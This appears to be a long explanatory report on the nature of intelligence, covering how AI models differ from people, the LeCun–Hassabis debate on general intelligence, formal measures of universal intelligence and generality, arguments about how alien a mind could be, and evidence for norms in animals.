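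It is also hard to predict what else this training will produce. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes progress by the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the piece of text that comes next rose from 37% to 40% and then to over 45%. Over the same range, models went from fluent conversation to new results in mathematics, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which point.

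Training sometimes leads AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter was shifted by a fixed number of places. It got 51% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a careful person would do about equally well on both. The gap in GPT-4's scores is evidence that it worked differently, and it seems to have been partly guessing what the message was likely to be.

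By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while large models train on trillions, so a model can recall a similar case where the child would have to work out the answer. The child has also spent those years handling objects and being corrected by people who know her, which may be why a car wash puzzle gives her no trouble.

Differences in memory and speed can also lead models to solve problems differently from people. A person can hold only a few items in mind and has to simplify a long problem, whereas a model can work with the full text of a book and generate hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to make one. Methods that would be hopeless for a person, such as trying everything plausible and checking each result, can therefore be sensible for a model.

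Developers can also copy a model with everything it has learned, while each person has to learn from the beginning. Hindustan Times reports that in one experiment at Anthropic, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. A thousand engineers on such a project would have had different educations, whereas copies of one model share blind spots. When one copy checks another's work, it may therefore miss the same mistake.

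## Could any intelligence be good at everything?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. A general one, as Hassabis seems to use the word, could learn to do well in any of them, given enough time and resources.

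Neither man was talking about the human general factor, which is inferred from correlations between people's test scores. Those scores can correlate even if everyone is hopeless at most conceivable tasks. Steven Pinker, who also calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, makes this distinction in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*.

### The case for specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Much as Moravec did, they argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival. We are poor at most other things but rarely notice, because we judge ourselves by human standards. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player of all time, yet it isn't very hard to write a program that beats him. On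 the podcast, LeCun attributed this to memory, because choosing a move means searching a branching tree of possible games, and people can't hold enough of it in mind.

Carlsen loses to computers, so people aren't the best possible chess players, but they could still be general learners. A general learner only has to be able to learn chess, not play it better than anything else could. Hassabis replied that it is amazing people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Our ancestors didn't need chess to survive, so people's ability to invent and play it is better evidence that human intelligence is general than that it is specialized.

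The second argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at those. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that we should use different AI systems for predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

How far a generalist falls behind a specialist depends on how much its tasks have in common. Suppose two systems each have 100 units of computing power for training. One uses it all on protein folding, while the other has to learn ten tasks, including protein folding. If the tasks have nothing in common, each gets 10 units. But if the second system can use 80 units on something all ten tasks need, such as reading or planning, and 2 more on each task, every task benefits from 82 units. The specialist is still ahead at protein folding, but a generalist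 with 125 units, divided in the same proportions, would overtake it.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They add that tasks can also interfere with one another, and that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. This is a fair point about how to build such a model, but a system that contains many specialists can still be general as a whole.

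### Anything computable, given enough time

Hassabis agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he wrote that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and Hassabis claims that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data.

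A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out the instructions of a chess program by hand. If the program examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's work would take her almost two years without sleep. She can do the same things as the computer in principle, but she would run out of time in every timed game.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

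People can indeed grasp only a sliver of all possible rules, but that does not show that they are more specialised than anything else. Consider all the rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024 rules. Fewer than one in a thousand of these rules has a description shorter than 1,014 bits, which is barely less than the 1,024 bits needed to list every answer. Nearly all possible rules are therefore lists without a pattern, which no mind or machine could learn except by memorising them.

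Hassabis's argument also has a gap. It requires that brains can learn anything computable, but Turing universality means only that a machine with enough memory can run any program it is given. Working out the right program from examples is harder than running it. Even very simple devices are universal in Turing's sense, so universality can't be what makes brains intelligent.

### A score for every possible environment

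The idea of universal intelligence has an exact definition, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It turns their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
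- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
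- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on a particular universal computer, the reference machine.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. The environments can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity.

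Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. With this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

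Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. It can only play chess, which carries little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. A simple agent that just remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Though their work is one of the main sources of the idea of universal intelligence, they agree with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised.

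No intelligence could be good at everything, not even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the best expected reward, though no computer could run it. In one possible environment, pressing the left button first brings rewards forever and pressing the right one first brings nothing ever again. In another, the buttons are reversed. An agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first move, so whichever button it chooses would fail completely in one of them.

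### Whose idea of simple?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for very intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple.

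Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that some choices of machine bring AIXI's score as close to zero as you like, while others bring the score of an agent that does nothing as close as you like to the maximum. For example, suppose a machine gives 99.9% of the total weight to the environment with the rewarding left button. Any agent that presses left first then scores more than 0.999, and any other agent scores less than 0.001, however well they do in the other environments.

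Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. This is the weighting problem from the start of the report, except that here the choice of programming language sets the weights.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Turning the formula into a test also isn't straightforward, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), because no program can compute K for every environment. The formula gives "universal intelligence" a clear meaning, but we can't use it to determine how people would compare with machines.

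### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in 1997. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove one version of it by counting. Suppose there are n items, each with one of k possible labels, and a learner has seen the labels of m of them. There are k^(n−m) ways of labelling all the items that agree with what the learner has seen. For any unseen item, each of the k labels appears in k^(n−m−1) of these, or one in k, so whatever the learner predicts for that item will be right in exactly one in k of the possible cases.

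Suppose you have eaten three of five red berries, and all three were sweet. Each of the other two may be sweet or sour, so there are four possibilities. The table gives the number of correct predictions for three learners. One expects the pattern to continue, one expects it to reverse, and one guesses that the fourth berry is sweet and the fifth sour.

| Fourth and fifth berries | Pattern continues | Pattern reverses | Sweet, then sour |
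|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet, sweet | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweet, sour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sour, sweet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sour, sour | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three average one correct prediction out of two, and so would any other learner, however clever.

But the average counts all four possibilities equally, as if three sweet berries were no evidence about the next two. Suppose instead that both remaining berries are sweet nine times out of ten, and the other three possibilities share the remaining chance equally. The learner that expects the pattern to continue now averages 1.87 correct predictions, the mixed one 1.00 and the contrary one 0.13. In a world with regularities, some learners are better than others, and one learner can be good at a great many tasks if the same kinds of regularity recur across them.

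The theorem therefore supports LeCun only weakly. It rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, including the patternless ones, but Hassabis never claimed that one exists. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem against definitions like Legg and Hutter's, but it doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's definition, because that definition gives simple environments more weight and the theorem applies only if all possibilities count equally.

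A deeper problem is why we should expect the regularities to continue. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can't answer that they always have, because the theorem applies to this lesson from experience as well. They imagine a population of creatures with every possible rule for assigning one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. On each of three days, only those that respond correctly to that day's input survive. On the fourth day a new input arrives, and just one in 19 of the survivors gets it right. Selection has left them no better than chance on new inputs, because the original population wasn't weighted towards any kind of rule.

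Real evolution presumably didn't start from such a population, since simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones. That may explain why living things expect simple patterns, but it doesn't prove they are right to. Ebtekar and colleagues offer a more modest guarantee for an ideal learner that favours short programs and can consult everything we already know. The learner may still predict badly, but no method realistically available to us would do much better.

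### Measuring how fast a mind learns

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already seen. If two systems reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, unless it started with more knowledge of chess.

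This would help to test Hassabis's claim, because it replaces "given enough time and data" with a question about how much data. Goldfeder and colleagues also want to judge AI by how it learns, but they focus on speed, which can give a different result. A program might play ten million games against itself in a day, which is fast, but it learns very little from each game.

We can't use Chollet's measure to determine whether human intelligence is general, because someone has to choose the range of tasks it covers. Chollet uses human intelligence as the reference point and calls it general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that reference point and would include useful tasks that people can't do. But they don't define "useful", so someone still has to choose the tasks.

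A high score on a test of this kind also doesn't guarantee that people will find a system more useful. Dhar and colleagues compared language models' scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles with how often users preferred their answers, and found that users didn't necessarily prefer the models with higher scores. Users may also care about things like tone.

### Measuring the generality of one agent

The general factor describes a population, so it can't tell us how general one person or machine is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define a measure that can. It starts from the plot of success against difficulty that Dhar and colleagues later recommended, a curve ψ(h) giving the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. The area under this curve is the agent's capability, Ψ.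 If M is the area under h × ψ(h), then

spread = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality = 1 / spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. Its capability is 5 and M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. Like a specialist, it fails many easy tasks while solving some of the hardest.

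Capability and generality can also vary separately in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of mazes and found almost no correlation (0.03) between the two, after adjusting generality to a scale from −1 to 1. About 13% of the people had a generality below zero, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. In another test, people and computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some hard series but failed easier ones with other patterns. They had high capability but were less general than most of the people.

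This distinction settles part of the dispute. An agent can be perfectly general and still weak, so the fact that computers play chess better than Carlsen shows a limit on human capability, not on human generality. The distinction could also settle whether people have the blind spots LeCun describes, but only if both sides agree on what makes a task difficult. People fail at tasks that need little computation, such as long multiplication, so LeCun looks right if difficulty means the amount of computation required. If it means the effort a task takes a person, people will look general almost by definition.

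For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated difficulty from the length and running time of programs that could produce each series, without using people's scores. The 48 people still averaged 0.45 for generality, so they were fairly general by this standard too. But people invented letter series to test one another, and LeCun's claim is about tasks that nobody would think of putting in a human test.

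## Is there a limit to how unlike ours a mind could be?

Another mind could have the same abilities as ours but to a greater degree, like a person with a perfect memory who thinks a thousand times faster. It could have a different mix of abilities, as many animals and AI systems do. Or it could be unintelligible to us, so that we could never learn what it believed or wanted, however long we studied it. Few people doubt that the first two kinds are possible, but there is disagreement about whether the third is, and about how much any mind must have in common with ours.

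To compare the arguments, suppose a mat of living tissue covers the floor of a lagoon. It senses warmth, salt and pressure throughout the water and can release heat or chemicals anywhere. Hours before a storm, it warms the water near the inlet so that the currents will carry silt past instead of burying the mat. It represents only the warmth, salt and pressure at each place and how they will change. It doesn't divide the lagoon into objects, so it has no idea of a fish, a wave or a storm.

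### Many kinds of mind

The British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman argued for variety in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), which Ball (2022) quotes at length. Sloman wanted to classify minds by what they can do, including things that happen only inside them, such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem, and then to explain which mechanisms make those abilities possible. He expected many gaps and "not two but many extremes", and rejected both a single boundary between things with minds and things without and a smooth scale from less mind to more. Thermostats, which we wouldn't normally call minds, might be at one extreme.

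In later work Sloman added that a design can only be judged against a set of requirements, which he calls a niche. Comparing designs usually reveals trade-offs rather than a winner. The mat might be hopeless at finding hidden food, and a crow at managing currents, but this would not make either more intelligent overall.

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many. Their number is little evidence of how much they vary, because you can turn one program into infinitely many by adding instructions that do nothing. There could be infinitely many minds that all think much as we do.

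Sloman's paper is better support for variety, because animals and machines already have different mixes of abilities. But it is more a research plan than a proof that any particular strange mind could exist. It also gives little support to the idea of unintelligible minds, since a plan to describe minds by what they can and can't do assumes that we can describe them.

### Intelligence is not consciousness

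Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, borrowed Sloman's phrase in his essay "Conscious exotica" (2016) and mapped possible minds on two axes. One is human-likeness and the other is capacity for consciousness, and a brick ranks lowest on both.

Neither axis measures intelligence. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and doubts that human-level intelligence requires consciousness. He imagines an AI system that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and can't suffer. The mat could likewise feel pain or feel nothing, however well it managed its lagoon.

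Shanahan leaves one corner of the map empty, where capacity for consciousness would be high and human-likeness very low, and calls it the void of inscrutability. His reason, drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that words like "conscious" get their meaning from how we use them about beings with whom we share a world (*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, 2024). If we could make no sense of something's behaviour, those words wouldn't apply to it, and there would be no hidden fact about whether it was conscious. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) would put such a thing next to the brick, although the two might be far apart on a third axis, complexity.

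For strange cases, Shanahan asks whether we could arrange to meet the thing. A diver can follow an octopus around and offer it objects. This would be harder with a featureless white cube found on the Moon. Scientists might discover that the heat inside it came from a computation simulating a world with a creature in it, and then find a way to put an object of their own into that world. We would then be in the same position with the creature as with the octopus, able to interact with it but without proof that it was conscious.

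The mat is a difficult case for this approach. We could easily enter its lagoon, but Shanahan looks for purpose in how a creature moves around and deals with objects, and the mat does neither. Yet it keeps the silt off, which seems purposeful. Perhaps we should also look for purpose in the conditions a creature maintains. Shanahan expects such edge cases and doesn't want the idea of an encounter to become a strict definition.

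Human-likeness is also hard to treat as one axis. Language models are more human-like than bees in their use of language, but bees have bodies and share ancestors with us. Ranking the two on one axis requires deciding how much each similarity counts. Shanahan admits that his map wouldn't survive close philosophical scrutiny and says its purpose is rhetorical.

### Minsky's argument that aliens will think like us

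Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that we would be able to talk to intelligent aliens if they wanted to talk to us. The argument in Minsky (1985), *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, goes roughly like this:

1. Every mind has limited time, space and materials.
2. No two situations are exactly alike, so a mind can learn from experience only if it picks out features that recur.
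3. The cheapest way to do this is to divide scenes into objects and look for the causes of changes.
4. Evolution tries simple ideas before complicated ones, and the simplest ideas have no close alternatives, so separate searches will find the same ones.
5. Intelligent aliens will therefore share our ideas of objects, causes, goals and arithmetic.

Minsky's evidence about simple ideas comes from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They examined what each of the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines did. Some just stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. Every other machine that did anything interesting kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky saw this as the seed of counting. He thought any other way of counting would be so much more complicated that a mind would find the ordinary way first.

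Minsky also points out that you can't change arithmetic just a little. If you declare that 139 and 145 are the same number, 6 has to equal 0, and 4 + 5 has to equal 3. He calls such systems "utterly useless for keeping track of real things", but clocks work this way, except that 12 equals 0 instead of 6. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Some of the machines that Minsky dismissed for going round in circles could be seen as counting like a clock. A creature that lived by the tides might discover this kind of arithmetic first. We would easily understand it, though, so the example does little to weaken Minsky's conclusion.

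The step about objects is the weakest. Minsky works out only the case of arithmetic in detail and says he suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are similar, though he does give a separate argument for objects. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. A mind that took in every scene as a whole would never see the same one twice, so it would learn nothing. But if the features belong to ten objects with five features each, there are only 2^5 = 32 combinations for each object, or 320 in all.

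The mat can get a similar saving without objects. Suppose the 50 features are the states, warm or cold, of the water at 50 points in a row, and each point's state a minute from now depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three points have 2^3 = 8 combinations. If water behaves the same way everywhere, the mat has only those eight cases to learn, apart from the two ends of the row. Weather forecasters use a more elaborate version of this method, with programs that calculate pressure, wind and temperature at points on a grid. Storms appear in the results although the equations have no term for storms.

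So limited resources do force a mind to break its problems into parts, but the parts needn't be objects. Minsky could reply that objects still require less computation. To predict where a drifting log will be in an hour, the mat has to work forward minute by minute, while a mind that recognises the log can multiply the log's speed by the time. That reply is good for logs but poor for water that is constantly mixing. How useful objects are to a creature depends on how much of its surroundings stays intact while moving, which is Sloman's point about niches.

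Shanahan's experience with a game-playing program supports both sides. DeepMind's DQN learned Atari games from scratch, and he watched it play *Space Invaders* uselessly for hours before it became very good. He thought it lacked the understanding of objects and simple rules that people bring to the game. If so, a learner can become skilled without thinking in objects, but it learns slowly. However, watching a program play can't show whether it has developed something like an idea of objects.

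Separately trained AI models offer another partial test of whether different learners find the same ideas. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić that corrected the usual measures of similarity for the size of the models. After this correction, the evidence for Huh and colleagues' idea of a shared description of the world was much weaker, but the models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. This agreement is weak evidence about aliens, because people made the text and pictures that most models learn from.

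Minsky himself calls his arguments "very weak". He thinks they may apply only to fairly early stages of a mind's evolution, when it is still concerned with survival and with controlling the physical world. He was writing about aliens that can build spaceships. Nobody can build a spaceship without making parts and fitting them together, so those aliens probably think in objects. This reasoning doesn't extend to the mat, which builds nothing. Minsky's argument therefore gives us reason to expect some familiar ideas in minds that solve problems like ours, however different their mix of abilities, but it doesn't rule out unintelligible minds that solve other problems.

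### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) argued for a limit that doesn't depend on evolution. He considers the popular idea that people, cultures or aliens may have entirely different systems of concepts. He assumes that if two systems differ, so do the languages that express them, and that two languages express the same system if we can translate one into the other. A completely alien system would then need a language that we couldn't translate at all, and Davidson asks what reason we could have to call it a language.

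One answer is that the language organises the world in its own way. But you can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, and a language can likewise organise the world only by picking out things in it. If we can tell which things those are, Davidson thinks, the language must be very like our own.

Another answer is that the language fits the world, meaning that most of what its speakers believe is true. A completely alien system would then be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson objects that we have no notion of truth independent of translation. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we say it is true if and only if snow is white, and in doing so we translate it.

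Davidson gives another argument against the idea that part of a language could express radically different concepts. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and she says "Look at that handsome yawl." If she has a good view of the boat, she probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can work out what she means only by assuming that she is right about most of what she sees. The same applies to any speaker. Until we assume broad agreement, we can't identify a single mistake or disagreement. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares the same concepts, because he thinks that if it makes no sense to say systems of concepts differ, it makes no sense to say they are the same either.

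A mind that doesn't pick out objects, such as the mat's, needn't be unintelligible to us, though the passage about the closet might seem to rule it out. English has sentences such as "it's raining" and "it's getting warmer here", which describe a place without naming an object in it. If the mat produced signals, we could try to translate them into sentences like these. Davidson makes a similar point about the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that Hopi could not be matched with English but used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences meant. Any strange mind that a philosopher can describe in detail will have the same problem as an example of an unintelligible mind.

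The mat doesn't produce signals, however, and Davidson's argument is mainly about speakers. He extends it to belief by claiming that we probably can't attribute complicated beliefs to anyone whose words we can't translate. This seems right for a belief about, say, the value of perseverance. It is less convincing for simple beliefs, since the jays' searches are evidence of where they expect to find worms. We could similarly infer what the mat expects by comparing its actions with what the water does next. We would still have to assume that it is mostly right about the water, because otherwise we could learn almost nothing about its expectations from its actions.

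### Nagel's reply

Davidson's argument concerns what we could recognise or make sense of, but there might be minds that we are not clever enough to recognise. Thomas Nagel presses this objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He points out that some people never develop beyond the mental age of nine and can't learn to understand the theory of relativity. If they were the only people in the world, one of them might suspect that there were truths nobody like him could ever understand, and he would be right. We may be in the same position relative to some other being, or to reality itself. Thomas's *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* describes Nagel's view as a refusal to "cut reality down to our size".

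In Nagel's example, adults can follow what a nine-year-old thinks, but the nine-year-old can't follow everything adults think. Davidson says in parentheses that he will neglect such asymmetries, so he doesn't address the kind of case that best supports Nagel. If a mind could translate everything we say, but we could translate only some of what it says, it would still be a mind by any reasonable standard.

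The example of the nine-year-old and the physicist is good evidence that part of another mind's thinking could be beyond us, but not that all of it could. The child understands most of what the physicist says in everyday conversation, and the two live among the same everyday objects. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, as long as enough of it succeeds for us to make sense of the failures.

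Nagel accuses Davidson of idealism, meaning the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds Nagel's case against that view unconvincing and offers a different argument against it, but argues that Davidson doesn't hold the view. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* explains that Davidson could avoid idealism by allowing that there may be truths we could state in words we know but couldn't understand. For example, a sentence with a million nested clauses could consist entirely of ordinary words, but nobody could understand it.

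This is a fair defence of Davidson, but it leaves a much weaker limit on how unlike ours a mind could be. An alien's thoughts could be translatable into English and still be unintelligible to us, if no human could understand the translations.

### What would show that the mat thinks?

Managing a lagoon isn't enough to show that the mat thinks, because a thermostat manages a room without thinking. Complicated behaviour isn't enough either. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram points out that very simple rules can generate elaborate patterns, and that many physical systems produce patterns just as elaborate. Coral animals build on a larger scale than the pyramid builders did, but Minsky credits evolution with working out how. He thinks intelligence is distinguished by how fast it finds solutions. He estimates that evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed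 only hundreds of person-years.

So we should give the mat a problem that none of its ancestors faced, such as a pump that reverses the current whenever the mat releases heat. If its responses are fixed, it will keep warming the water and burying itself in silt. If it finds a new method within days, that is good evidence that it can work things out, though not that it is conscious. The evidence is stronger if the mat puts up with worse water for a while to get better water later.

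The experiment works only because we know something about what the mat needs. Otherwise we couldn't tell success from failure. Davidson therefore has a point even about creatures that don't speak, because we can't get evidence of intelligence from behaviour without interpreting some of it.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest studying a mind without that kind of interpretation, by looking inside it. They work on language models, but the method could apply to the mat. Researchers would find an internal pattern that recurs reliably and change it to test its effects, as Anthropic's researchers did with features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wouldn't need to know what the pattern stands for. Pierucci and colleagues call a pattern a "xeno-representation" if it stands for something that no human concept could capture.

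Such an experiment could show that a pattern affects behaviour, but not that it is part of a thought. The hormone melatonin rises in the dark, and taking it can make people sleepy. It tracks something in the world and affects behaviour, yet nobody thinks that melatonin in the blood is a thought about night.

We also don't know whether language models contain concepts we can't understand. Pierucci and colleagues show that if a model's internal states vary continuously, there are more ways to divide them up than there are finite descriptions. There are also more possible temperatures for a cup of tea than there are finite descriptions. The researchers accept that most of the divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the model does.

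*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the opposite conjecture, that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no untranslatable concepts that are vital to their behaviour. For now this is mostly a working assumption among researchers who try to explain how models work. As Pierucci and colleagues complain, these researchers tend to look for concepts they already have, so it isn't surprising that they find them.

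The best evidence for a mind partly beyond our understanding would be success at problems we do understand. If the mat kept defeating our pumps by methods nobody could explain after years of study, we would have good reason to think it was reasoning in a way we couldn't follow. A mind we couldn't understand in any respect could not provide such evidence. Nagel may be right that such a mind could exist, but we would have no reason to think any particular thing was one.

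## Do other animals have norms?

A creature can want things, predict events and work out how to get what it wants without any idea that somebody ought to behave in a certain way. Most Western philosophers since Aristotle have thought that all animals except humans are like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026). Over the past few decades, biologists and philosophers have begun to doubt that view.

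### Norm, habit or fear

Suppose the low-ranking chimpanzees in a group never touch food near the dominant male. They may have a norm against taking it. But they may just be used to leaving it alone, dislike that food, or be afraid of him.

One way to rule out taste and habit as reasons an animal copies its group is to let it choose between two foods in company and then alone. If it follows the group only in company, the others' presence must matter to it. Psychologists use this test on people, but in 2015 *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* reported no known study that had tried it on other primates. The test also can't separate a norm from fear, because a frightened animal behaves better in company too. It can also miss a norm, because people who have fully accepted one keep to it in private, for example by tipping a waiter they will never see again.

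Many researchers therefore study how bystanders react. A chimpanzee that attacks a thief may only be defending its own food, but one that punishes the theft of another's food seems to object to theft. In an experiment by Katrin Riedl and colleagues, dominant chimpanzees didn't punish a thief that took another chimpanzee's food, even when the victim was a relative. They did retaliate when they lost their own food, by collapsing a food table. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain the rules that primates follow.

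Chimpanzees sometimes intervene in other chimpanzees' fights. Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, cite an analysis of 5,500 conflicts that included 94 impartial interventions, mostly by high-ranking animals. But a peaceful group benefits the peacemaker too. Perhaps the clearest case of third-party punishment is in cleaner wrasses, which eat parasites off larger fish but prefer the fish's mucus. Males chase females that eat the mucus. The male also has something to gain, because a larger fish that is bitten may swim off before he has finished eating.

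### Two accounts of animal norms

The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks an animal can have norms without thinking about what others believe. On her account, naïve normativity, the animal has to recognise agents, tell its own group from outsiders, learn the group's ways from others, and be sensitive to whether behaviour fits those ways. This sensitivity consists of feelings, such as being upset by a breach. Andrews thinks many animals meet the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to establish, since an animal may also be upset because something hurt or startled it.

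Andrews also worked with Westra, Fitzpatrick and eight others on a definition that leaves out the animal's mind almost entirely. The definition, from *In search of animal normativity* (2024), is "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". Animals gathering at the only water hole in a dry area don't meet it, because thirst explains the pattern. A pattern is socially maintained only if it persists because of how others react to those who keep to it or break it. For example, they might attack or avoid an animal that breaks it, or accept and teach one that conforms. The animals that react needn't be bystanders or intend to punish anyone.

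The approach comes from research on animal culture. In the 1990s some psychologists refused to call potato washing in Japanese macaques cultural unless the monkeys taught or imitated one another. Research advanced faster once biologists began identifying traditions before investigating the mechanisms behind them.

An experiment with vervet monkeys shows what evidence this definition requires. Experimenters taught some groups to prefer blue corn and others to prefer pink. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to the local colour, although both were available. This could be mere copying. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes writes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that the switch would be evidence of a norm if the newcomers made it because residents rewarded the local choice or punished the other one. Two chimpanzees who joined a zoo group provide slightly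 stronger evidence. Females in that group had a habit of walking with crossed arms, which slowed them down. One newcomer took up the habit and later seemed better integrated than the other, who didn't. With only two animals, though, the difference could easily be due to temperament.

Under the definition by Westra and colleagues, a behavior can be a norm even if animals follow it out of fear of retaliation. If subordinates leave food alone because dominants would attack them, that counts as a norm. So does the march of Mormon crickets, which eat members of the swarm that don't keep moving. The researchers accept this consequence. Their definition is useful in the field because observers can use it to decide what to record, but an animal can satisfy it without thinking that anything ought to be done. Even on this broad view, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra call the present evidence for norms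 in other species "only suggestive" in *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024).

### Chimpanzees watching an infanticide

To test how bystanders react when they have nothing at stake, Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues showed 17 chimpanzees in two Swiss zoos films of chimpanzees they didn't know. One film showed chimpanzees attacking and killing infants. The others showed chimpanzees killing a small monkey, adults fighting, and peaceful activities such as cracking nuts. Each film repeated three 20-second scenes six times. At the first showing, the chimpanzees watched the infanticide film for 27% of the time and the others for 6 to 8%.

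Novelty doesn't explain the difference. The chimpanzees had never seen a hunt, but infants had been killed in both groups before. Mothers with dependent young watched no longer than the rest. Only the infanticide film contained infant screams, but the chimpanzees looked just 17% longer while an infant was screaming, and that difference could have been due to chance.

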